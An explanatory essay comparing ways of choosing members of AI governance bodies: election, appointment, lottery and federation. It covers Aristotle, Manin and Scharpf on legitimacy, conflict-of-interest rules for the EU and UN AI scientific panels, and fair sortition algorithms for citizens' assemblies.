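# Choosing the members of AI governance bodies: election, appointment, lottery and federation compared

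## What a selection method decides

AI governance bodies are the panels, agencies, boards and assemblies that advise on artificial intelligence, regulate it, or oversee the companies that build it. Some belong to governments or international organisations, others to single firms. How a body's members are chosen affects both what they know and whether outsiders accept their decisions. A country setting up a new AI body with 15 seats, for example, must decide who will fill them and what entitles those people to serve.

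Most proposals use one of five methods or a mix of them. *Appointment* means that an official or institution already in authority, such as a minister, names the members. *Co-optation* means that a body's existing members choose the new ones. In an *election*, voters choose among candidates, and the voters may be the whole public or only the members of some organisation. *Sortition* fills seats by random draw, as is still done for juries. It is also used for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a public question and make recommendations, though organisers now often use an algorithm to balance the draw by age, region and similar traits. In *federated selection*, member groups such as countries, professions or local assemblies each send delegates to a central body, and may or may not bind them with instructions.

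### The five parts of a method

Knowing whether a body is elected or drawn by lot does not settle who chooses its members or who is eligible. A random draw among forty insiders, for example, would still produce a board of insiders. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle asks three things about any public office: who appoints, from whom, and how. Either all the citizens appoint or only some do; they appoint from everybody or from a class defined by something like property, birth or merit; and they use votes, lots, or votes for some posts and lots for others. These options combine into twelve arrangements (2 × 2 × 3). Aristotle counts an arrangement as popular when all appoint from all, whether by vote or by lot. When some appoint from some, he calls it oligarchic, meaning rule by a few, usually the rich, even if they use lots.

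Aristotle's questions cover only how members are chosen. For a modern agency, what happens once they are in office matters about as much. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built an index of how independent regulators are from elected politicians. For the people at the top, *The independence of regulatory authorities* lists the length of their term, whether a single minister or a wider group appoints them, whether anyone can dismiss them, whether they can serve again, and whether they may hold other public offices. Longer terms count as more independent. The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009*, a survey of 175 regulators in 88 countries, found that the head and board typically serve fixed, renewable five-year terms. Renewal can weaken independence, because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

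Putting the ancient and modern questions together gives five parts, and any method has to settle all of them:

1. The **pool**: the people open to selection, once eligibility rules and willingness to serve have narrowed the field.
2. **Nomination**: who puts forward names from the pool.
3. The **selector**: the person, body or electorate that makes the choice, unless a lottery makes it instead.
4. The **term**: how long members serve, and whether they can serve again.
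5. **Removal**: who can dismiss a member early, and on what grounds.

Ancient Athens had about 700 administrative posts. Manin (1997) reports in *The Principles of Representative Government* that the Athenians filled about 600 of them by lot. They elected people to posts where they thought skill was vital, mainly the generals and the senior financial officials.

| | Magistrates drawn by lot | Elected generals |
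|---|---|---|
| Pool | Male citizens of 30 or over | Male citizens of 30 or over |
| Nomination | Volunteers only | Any eligible citizen could stand |
| Selector | A lottery machine | The voters |
| Term | One year, never twice in the same post | One year, with no limit on re-election |
| Removal | Vote of no confidence in the Assembly, then a trial | The same |

The Athenians examined people chosen by lot before they took office, but on matters such as taxes, military service and treatment of their parents, not on competence. Ten times a year the Assembly voted on the magistrates, and any citizen could propose a vote against one of them. A magistrate who lost the vote was suspended immediately and tried, and even those who survived had to account for their conduct on leaving office. Everyone knew this in advance, so people who doubted their own ability had strong reasons not to enter the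 lottery. Manin concludes that, chance apart, access to office depended on each candidate's assessment of himself. It is harder to say how well this worked, since fear of prosecution presumably kept out timid people as well as unfit ones.

### Four kinds of body

The qualities a member needs depend on the body's work, and AI bodies do at least four kinds. A *scientific assessment* body reports on the state of the evidence, so its members must be able to tell a sound result from a weak one. One example is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke sees promise in the panel because it could give governments a shared base of evidence for policy. A *regulator* makes and enforces binding rules. Its members need some understanding of AI, but also of law and of how companies respond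 to rules, so a brilliant engineer may be poor at the job.

An *oversight body inside a company* checks decisions in which the managers have a stake. Technical skill helps, but a member who cannot say no to the managers is of little use however skilled. Finally, a *value-judgement body* decides questions on the public's behalf, such as which uses of AI to forbid or how much risk to accept for a given benefit. DemocracyNext, an organisation that favours sortition, argues that questions about AI are political and social as well as technical, and so need democratic deliberation. Much like jurors, members of such a body must be able to follow a briefing, hear both sides and weigh them honestly.

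People have argued for a long time about which jobs need experts. Socrates, as Xenophon reports him, mocked the Athenians for choosing officials by lot when nobody would choose a ship's pilot, an architect or a flute-player that way. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen, on whose work Manin relies, replies that Athenian magistrates were meant to prepare business and carry out decisions, while the Assembly and the courts decided what the city would do. This slightly understates the role of people chosen by lot, since the Council of 500, also chosen that way, set the Assembly's agenda and negotiated with foreign ambassadors. Rousseau, in *Elections*, a chapter of the *Social Contract* (1762), argued that posts needing special talents, such as military ones, should be filled by choice. He thought lot would do for posts such as judgeships, where good sense, justice and integrity are enough, but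 on the demanding condition that the state is well constituted, because in such a state all the citizens have those qualities.

Aristotle considered the argument that experts should judge and choose other experts. For example, physicians should answer to physicians, and people who know geometry should choose a geometer. He gave two replies. First, many ordinary people may judge better together than a few good ones, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner one person pays for, though he doubted that this holds for every crowd. Second, in some arts the user is a better judge than the maker, as the person who lives in a house knows it better than the builder does and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook.

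The argument from the house applies only partly to AI. People who use an AI system, or who have had a benefits office use one on them, know things about its effects that the developers do not. But nobody learns from ordinary use that a model could help someone make a weapon, the way a resident learns that a roof leaks. So the argument supports lay members on a body that makes value judgements much better than on a scientific panel. Few real bodies do only one kind of work, though. A regulator that sets a limit on "unacceptable" risk has to estimate the risk and also decide what is acceptable, and people well qualified to make the estimate have no special standing to make that decision.

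### By what right

The question about the 15 seats concerns both competence and legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. Good performance does not guarantee that belief. Social media, Abiri's example, gave far more people the means to publish but still ran into a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

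In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) distinguishes two grounds for such belief. *Input legitimacy* ("government by the people") rests on trust that governing processes respond to what the governed want, and *output legitimacy* ("government for the people") rests on trust that policies solve their common problems. An AI body has input legitimacy when people accept it because of who took part and how they came to be there, and output legitimacy when people accept it because of the quality of its results.

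Giandomenico Majone, a theorist of regulation, came close to arguing that good results are enough to make regulators in the European Union legitimate. On this view, rules that make the economy more efficient raise general welfare without hurting any significant interest, so regulators need protection from politics more than they need a popular mandate. Scharpf disagrees, because any regulation of competition produces winners and losers among the competitors. Opening monopoly services to competition, for example, may have helped consumers, but it also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Scharpf holds that strength in one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for weakness in the other, and that the need for justification grows with the importance of the interests at stake. If that is right, a thin mandate is enough for a panel that summarises research but not for a body that can take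 a product off the market.

Democracies let unelected central bankers and regulators make policy, but legislation sets their purposes and powers, and Scharpf points out that an ordinary law can usually revoke their independence. In effect, their input legitimacy comes from a parliament. A global AI body has no parliament to give it that legitimacy. It also could not simply put matters to a world vote, because majority rule presupposes a political community whose members accept being outvoted by one another, and not every group of people is such a community.

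People may also accept a body's decisions because its procedures are fair. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this "throughput" legitimacy because it concerns how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process between input and output is. Abiri draws on research by Tom Tyler, which found that people more readily accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when the authorities explain them in ways that signal neutrality, respect and a willingness to listen. This *procedural legitimacy* is the easiest kind for an unelected body to acquire, but it has limits. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body, reviews the company's content decisions and gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary and can justify how a company moderates speech, but argues that they cannot justify the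 company holding that power at all.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades AI governance arrangements separately on legitimacy and accountability. The top mark for legitimacy requires authorisation through a deliberative legislative process, along with public reasons that people of different outlooks could accept. The top mark for accountability requires an independent forum that can obtain information, debate it and impose consequences. Separating the two makes sense because a parliament could properly authorise a body but leave nobody able to dismiss its members.

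### Lot, election and the principle of distinction

Older political writers regarded election as less democratic than lot, though most people today would look to an election for input legitimacy. Aristotle reports the common view that filling offices by lot is democratic and filling them by election oligarchic. Montesquieu, in *Spirit of Laws* (1748), held that lot is natural to democracy and choice to aristocracy, because a draw offends no one and gives every citizen some hope of serving. He also thought lot defective on its own, and credited the Athenian lawgiver Solon with correcting it through volunteering, examination and the threat of prosecution. Rousseau agreed that lot suits democracy but dismissed Montesquieu's reasons. He valued lot because the result depends on no human will. Since this argument is about favouritism, it would hold even if the people in the draw did not resemble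 the public at all.

It may seem odd to call election aristocratic when everyone can vote and anyone can stand. Manin's explanation has four steps:

- Voters may treat candidates as unequally as they like. An examiner, such as those who long selected officials in China, applies a standard announced beforehand, but a voter need not have a standard or give a reason.
- Choosing requires a difference. A trait that most people share cannot single out one candidate, because rivals will have it too, so the winner needs a trait that is both valued and rare. This holds even where voters would like someone similar to themselves.
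- Attention goes to people who stand out.
- Making a candidate known costs money, which favours those who can raise it.

Voters tend to elect people they regard as superior to themselves in some respect. The founders of representative government in England, France and the United States believed that elected representatives would and should have higher social standing than their voters, a view that *The Principles of Representative Government* calls the *principle of distinction*.

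Manin reaches this result by reasoning rather than by measurement. He doubts that comparing elected assemblies with their electorates would convince anyone, because the countries concerned have always been unequal and a critic could attribute any difference to that. The theory therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also concerns superiority as voters see it, which may have little to do with the job. Montesquieu thought the people good at choosing because they could go by plain facts, such as a general's victories or a judge's diligence. His next example is a man they choose for his riches. Skill in AI is mostly not a plain fact. Few voters could tell whether a researcher's safety tests were any good, but all could recognise a famous name, so a public election for the 15 seats might well produce members distinguished for something other than the skills the job requires.

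Expertise in AI is spread very unevenly, but on the democratic view, everyone who has to live with the results of AI has an equal claim to a say in how others use it. Every selection method faces this conflict. Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, which gives each person the same, from proportional equality, which gives to each according to some measure such as merit. He accepted only measures relevant to what is being given out. The best flutes should go to the best players rather than the best born, and nobody has a claim to office because of his height. He thought a state ordered wholly by either kind of equality would not last, so it should use numerical equality in some matters and proportional equality in others. His compromise let ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account, but not hold the great offices individually. In terms of the five parts, this makes the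 public the selector and gives it a role in removal, but keeps the pool narrow. Advocates of sortition want to open the pool as well.

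## The supply of AI experts and their conflicts of interest

Every selection method is limited by its pool of candidates. A minister can appoint only people who are willing to serve, voters can choose only among those who stand, and a plain lottery will on average reproduce the mix of people who enter it. Appointment, unlike a plain lottery, lets a minister seek out independent experts, but the minister can just as easily seek out friends of the industry. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, used to work for them, or do research with their money. So whatever method it uses, a country with 15 expert seats to fill must first decide who counts as an expert and which ties should disqualify someone.

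### Who counts as an expert

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 people to advise regulators, mainly on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Candidates for the first panel needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, plus "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

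- testing what models can do and what effects they have
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- misuse and other risks from deployment, including weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- the use of AI in cyberattacks
- the security of the developers themselves
- risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, such as loss of control
- measuring the computing power used in training

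A strict doctorate rule would exclude engineers who learned by building systems. Accepting equivalent experience admits them, but then somebody has to decide what is equivalent. Requiring scientific impact disadvantages people whose best work is secret, such as those who protect a company's models from theft, even though that is one of the eight areas. The list touches on social effects by mentioning fundamental rights and economic impact, but a labour lawyer who had never studied general-purpose models would probably struggle to qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, is broader, covering expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. The Commission narrowed the field in its call because the rules on general-purpose models were starting to apply.

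The UN's scientific panel has a looser standard. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields" and an interdisciplinary perspective, and does not mention a degree. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a journalist, a philosopher, a former physician and a specialist in children's rights online, alongside many computer scientists. Such a panel can cover the effects of AI on society much better than a panel of model testers, but only some of its members could check whether a particular safety test was sound.

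Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want the outside auditors of leading AI companies to have deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance. They accept that one organisation may not have all of this expertise and suggest that several could work together. The same reasoning applies to a board. Fifteen members can cover the four fields between them, so it makes sense to require deep expertise from each member but only expect the board as a whole to cover every field.

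Many people are willing to serve. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Yet some of the same experts appear in several places. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, co-chairs the UN panel and is also listed among the EU members on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. He also co-wrote the auditing paper with Brundage and several other members of the EU panel. This overlap may reflect a real shortage of people with the right knowledge, or only the appeal of a well-known name.

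### How many have ties to industry

A person has a conflict of interest when they must exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, a 2025 study of research on language technology, takes this definition from earlier work and adds that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. The EU panel's declaration form also covers interests that others might reasonably *perceive* as compromising. That is sensible for a body that needs outsiders to trust it, but it makes the definition considerably broader.

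Estimates of how many researchers have such ties range from under 5% to a large majority because they measure different things. Joint posts are the rarest kind. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a study of many disciplines, including AI, in which between under 3% and 4.6% of authors belonged to both a university and a company. Industry funding is more common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry funded 0.6% of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, though public and non-profit institutions were still the main funders. These figures probably understate the companies' role, since they include only funding recorded in a publication database, and companies can support research with more than money.

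About 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, according to research cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). Those who stay in universities often have ties to it too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point worked for Big Tech or received funding or awards from it. This measure is very broad, since it counts a small award from ten years ago the same as a current salary.

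If a body needs people who have built advanced systems, its pool is narrower still. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports from 2024 AI Index data that industry produced 90% of notable AI models that year. The figure counts models, not people, but it suggests that most of the hands-on experience is in industry. Money is a large part of the reason. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

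According to the same work, corporate safety research tends to concentrate on making and testing models before release, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. A panel drawn from this field could share those priorities even if its members were scrupulously honest.

### The EU and UN rules

The EU and UN panels handle conflicts quite differently.

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
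|---|---|---|
| Current employees of AI companies | Ineligible | Eligible |
| Past ties | Candidates declare the last five years | Candidates disclose conflicts; no set period |
| Individual declarations | Public | Not public as of July 2026 |
| Limit per employer | None stated | Two members |
| Conflict procedure | Commission officials decide | Left to the panel's own rules |

The EU's ban also covers people whose contract with an AI provider could affect their independence, and it lasts for the whole term. Applicants answer questions on the European Commission's form about jobs, consulting, advisory boards and research support, including support for their institution. The questions also cover investments of more than €10,000 in a relevant company, patents, public positions and the interests of close family. Answering "yes" does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials decide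 whether the interest amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can refuse the appointment or keep the member out of certain discussions and votes.

The ban therefore covers only current ties and leaves officials to judge past ones. A researcher could resign from an AI company one week and apply the next. The ban also applies only to this panel. In June 2026, the same week it announced the panel's members, the Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an adviser on industrial AI. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, reports that the appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules, and that a Green lawmaker who had worked on those rules objected.

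Candidates for the UN panel must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and keep their disclosures up to date. The UN General Assembly did not require these disclosures to be published or decide what should happen when a member has a conflict. Oweke points out that the panel's own leaders have to write the rules on conflicts, whereas member states set them for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. The limit of two members per affiliation restrains any single company but not the industry, since twenty companies could fill all forty seats.

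Oweke counts four of the forty members with primary posts at large US technology firms, and therefore doubts that the panel can be fully insulated from the industry. The United Nations biographies place the four at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. All four would be ineligible for the EU panel. Including a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing raises the count to six. Counting everyone whose biography mentions founding or running a technology business raises it to about eleven, still well short of a majority. That group includes the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a research laboratory.

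In July 2026, after the panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not established its independence. The panel's report named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of individual members' interests. The critics object that outsiders have to take the members' independence on trust. They say this is not evidence of capture, which is when a body comes to serve the interests it was set up to oversee.

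Tucker and colleagues compare three practices. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' disclosure forms. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Publication lets journalists and rivals look for conflicts that officials missed, while confidential review may draw franker answers from members and protect their families' privacy somewhat. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations, as the medicines agency does, and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. Combining the two seems right, because publishing conflicts that nobody has the power to act on does little except damage trust.

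Some of their criticism concerns influence that a financial declaration would not reveal. The report warns that developers often assess their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers, such as benchmark scores. Its emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk also matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. The overlap could equally reflect sound judgement about what matters most, and the critics ask the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. The critics come from the same small pool of experts. The article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

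Two months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed. Such ties run through a third party, so a rule about employees and contractors might not cover them.

### What the remedies cost

All the remedies depend on people declaring their ties, which they do not always do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a 2024 article on how evidence should guide AI policy, which did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit industry affiliations. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

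*Divestment*, or selling one's shares, deprives a body of the least expertise, because people who sell keep their knowledge. It would mainly deter founders and employees with shares in private companies, who may be unable to sell. But it doesn't remove conflicts that come from a salary, a research grant or the hope of a future job, which probably matter more than shares for most academics.

*Recusal* means that a member stays out of one decision, so the body keeps their knowledge for everything else. It suits questions about a single company, such as whether one model poses a systemic risk, although an employee of a rival may have a stake in that too. It hardly works for a general report on AI, because someone employed by a large developer has an interest in almost every chapter. Recusal can also leave a decision to a few members, such as six if nine of 15 have to step aside.

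A *cooling-off period* is a required gap between working in industry and serving on the body. Brundage and colleagues recommend such gaps for auditors, both before and after their service. A gap before service excludes the people with the most recent inside knowledge, which is a serious loss when the technology changes within months. A gap after service addresses members' hopes of a future industry job, which a declaration of past ties would not reveal. This later gap would probably deter younger researchers most, because many of them expect to work in industry.

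Before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a stricter rule in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They would have barred current employees of companies or governments from the panel's core committee, along with consultants who earn significant sums from either, but would have allowed former employees. This would have excluded staff of government AI safety institutes as well as AI companies. They write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". To keep some of that information, they would add an industry advisory council and let each working group of 15 to 20 experts include up to three with ties to industry or civil society.

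### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the pool matters and what a cap would change. Suppose a government draws 15 members at random from 400 qualified experts, and *K* of the 400 have ties to industry. The hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody can be picked twice, gives the chance that exactly *k* of the 15 have ties:

P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × C(400 − *K*, 15 − *k*) ÷ C(400, 15)

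Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. Adding the results for every *k* from 8 to 15 gives the chance of a conflicted majority.

| Experts with ties | Chance of a conflicted majority |
|---|---|
| 120 (30%) | 0.05 |
| 160 (40%) | 0.21 |
| 200 (50%) | 0.50 |
| 240 (60%) | 0.79 |
| 280 (70%) | 0.95 |

Doubling the share of experts with conflicts of interest from 30% to 60% makes a conflicted majority about sixteen times as likely. Both percentages could describe the same 400 people. If 120 of them work for AI companies and another 120 have only received research money from one, the chance of a conflicted majority is 0.05 when only jobs count as conflicts and 0.79 when funding counts too. All ties count equally in this calculation, though, and members with ties to competing companies might not vote together.

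Now suppose that 240 of the experts have ties and the government caps their seats at three, as in the working groups that Morse and colleagues proposed. It draws three members from the 240 and twelve from the other 160. This rules out a conflicted majority, whereas an unrestricted draw would select three or fewer experts with ties only about once in 600 attempts. But the experts no longer have equal chances. The cap lowers the chance of a seat from 3.75% to 1.25% for an expert with ties and raises it to 7.5% for one without.

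The cap also limits the body's knowledge. If 40 of the 400 have helped to build one of the most advanced models, and all 40 have industry ties, an unrestricted draw has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. That chance falls to about 42% under the cap and to zero under a complete ban. The government could reserve one of the three capped seats for this group, which would guarantee one member with that experience. It could instead keep such people off the body and have the members question them as witnesses, but the members would then need to know enough to ask the right questions.

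## Drawing citizens by lot

A citizens' assembly draws its members from the general public rather than from a list of experts. If everyone agreed to serve, a simple lottery would be enough, giving each person in a population of *n* a *k*/*n* chance of one of the *k* seats. But most people decline, so organisers use a four-step procedure.

Organizers begin by inviting thousands of people at random. For a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, obtained 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, balanced by age and sex and including people as young as 16. Those who accept form the pool from which members are drawn. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2 to 5% of those invited accept, which would mean 140 to 350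 volunteers for the Swiss assembly.

The organisers also set quotas, usually in proportion to the population. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans, 12 to 20 undecided voters, and 30 to 36 people with a college degree. An algorithm then picks a random panel that meets every quota.

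Quotas are necessary because some groups accept invitations more often than others. Graduates, for example, are usually overrepresented among volunteers. An assembly on AI probably also attracts people who already have strong feelings about AI, and quotas on age or education would not correct for that.

But quotas also make equal chances impossible. Suppose that 1,000 people volunteer for the Wisconsin panel and 600 of them have degrees. Equal chances would give each volunteer a 10% chance and produce a panel with about 60 graduates. The quota allows at most 36 graduates, so their chances can average no more than 6%, while everyone else's must average at least 16%.

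These unequal chances among volunteers can make chances in the whole population *more* equal. If *q* is a person's probability of volunteering when invited, the 2020 method gives each volunteer *i* this chance of a seat:

π(*i*) = *k* × (1/*q*(*i*)) ÷ (the sum of 1/*q* over all volunteers)

If 4% of graduates and 2% of non-graduates volunteer, the method gives each graduate in the pool half a non-graduate's chance of selection, which cancels out the difference in volunteering rates. Nobody can directly observe a person's probability of volunteering, *q*, so the method estimates it by comparing volunteers with survey data on the population. It also assumes that everyone has some chance of saying yes. Someone who cannot leave a sick relative for three weekends has no chance, so a volunteer with similar recorded characteristics takes their place.

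### Raising the lowest chances

Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection, but how unequal the chances are depends on how the panel is chosen. Until recently, organisers used *greedy* algorithms, which choose members one at a time. Each member is picked at random from people who seem unlikely to make the quotas impossible to meet later. These algorithms could find panels that met the quotas, which is a hard computational problem, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

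Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, instead work out the chances before making the draw. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, has four steps:

1. Start with a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. Decide how likely each panel should be, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. Break ties by raising the second-lowest chance, and so on.
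3. Find the valid panel that would improve the result most, add it to the collection and recalculate.
4. When no new panel would help, draw one panel using the final probabilities.

There are usually far too many valid panels to list, but a theorem guarantees that a small collection is enough for the best possible result. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, a greedy algorithm that the Sortition Foundation in Britain had used, on data from ten real assemblies. Four of them show the range of results:

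| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 250 | 20 | 8.0% | At most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of selection close to zero. The exception, in the last row, had unusually loose quotas. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than *anyone* had under LEXIMIN. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all chances are equal, was a median of 12 percentage points lower under LEXIMIN than under LEGACY in the nine assemblies.

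The people LEGACY almost never selected were mostly those whose traits were all overrepresented in the pool. They can't fully make up for this by volunteering more often, because the lowest chance of selection was typically less than a hundredth of the average. The average citizen volunteers 2 to 5% of the time, so nobody can volunteer 100 times as often.

The new method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, then drew three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting the panels they were on.

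### Cheating, randomness and dropouts

LEXIMIN raises low chances but puts no ceiling on high ones. Volunteers report their own traits, so someone who guesses which rare combination the quotas require can claim to have it and be certain of a seat, as Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, point out. Minimising the highest chance would remove most of the incentive to lie, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Their alternative, Goldilocks, minimises a sum that penalises both extremes:

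(highest chance ÷ average chance) + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

A larger γ gives more weight to protecting people with low chances of selection. With γ set to 1, Goldilocks came close to the best possible result for both the lowest and the highest chances in most of the real assemblies studied. Cheating could be a particular problem for an AI assembly that set quotas on attitudes to AI, since organisers can check a volunteer's age but not their opinions.

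Two lotteries can also give everyone the same chances and still differ in how random they are. Suppose four people want two seats. One lottery picks either Ann and Bob or Carl and Dina, each with probability 1/2. Another gives each of the six possible pairs a probability of 1/6. Everyone has a 50% chance either way, but Ann and Carl can serve together only under the second lottery. LEXIMIN tends to resemble the first, because it chooses among so few panels.

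de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, give every valid panel the same probability. In effect, their algorithm, MAXENTROPY, draws *k* volunteers at random, checks the quotas, and starts again if the panel fails. Doing this literally would take far too long, so the algorithm counts the valid panels instead. The name refers to entropy, a measure of randomness equal to −Σ *p* log *p* over the panels' probabilities, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal.

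MAXENTROPY drew a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies. On the 47 that allowed a full comparison, the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4%, compared with 2.1% for LEGACY and 8.0% for LEXIMIN, but MAXENTROPY's panels contained a wider variety of people. The researchers also removed one quota at a time and checked whether each method would still meet it by chance. In many cases LEXIMIN could not, because it used only a few panels and none of them met the missing quota. This is a drawback for an AI assembly, since organisers are unlikely to set quotas for everything that matters, such as whether AI threatens a person's job.

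A combined version makes the draw as random as possible while keeping each volunteer's chance at LEXIMIN's level. It produced almost as much variety as MAXENTROPY, but finished in time for only 48 of the 86 assemblies. No method makes the draw a pure lottery. In more than half of the 47 assemblies, each method gave at least one volunteer a near-certain seat.

Some of the people chosen then fail to turn up. Across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found especially high dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education. Dropouts therefore tend to undo the balance that the quotas created. Organisers often choose alternates, but they have to do so before they know who will drop out.

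The researchers use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who best restore the quotas on average. When the estimates were correct, a reserve half the size of the panel did as well as having every unused volunteer on call. But in tests on the actual dropouts from three American assemblies, the estimates were accurate for only one. For the other two, assuming that everyone was equally likely to drop out worked better.

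*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) presents a way to choose a panel at the outset that can withstand errors in estimates of who will drop out. It also lets organisers set a minimum and maximum for each volunteer's chance of selection. In tests using data from six Australian assemblies, removing limits that kept these chances nearly equal reduced the largest departure from a quota by 30 to 80% of that quota's upper limit. For a group with at most ten seats, that is three to eight people. Organisers who expect many dropouts must therefore decide how much equality among volunteers to give up for a panel that still resembles the public on the day.

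### Citizens' panels on AI

Two recent panels on AI were small and advisory. The Swiss assembly had 40 members. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that they made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, and that the final report also drew on a survey of 734 residents. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 29 residents worked for about 40 hours over three weekends in spring 2026. Their task was to recommend how the county administration should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

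Both panels could only make recommendations, but Snohomish County can change its own practices, whereas the Swiss organiser was a research centre with no authority to carry out the proposals. The best-known assemblies were more directly connected to lawmaking. Ireland's parliament commissioned assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, and the referendums that followed changed the constitution.

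Ireland may now try the same with AI. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should deal with AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly in the United Kingdom, and the Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for making citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

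### The case for lot in AI governance

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) object to leaving AI governance to a specialist agency and scientific advisers, because AI will affect billions of people who have no part in the decisions. They argue that random selection brings in a range of experience that elections and expert panels miss, so the resulting policies fit public preferences better and people are more likely to accept them. They propose a global assembly to set the outer limits for AI and draft a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies to write specific policies.

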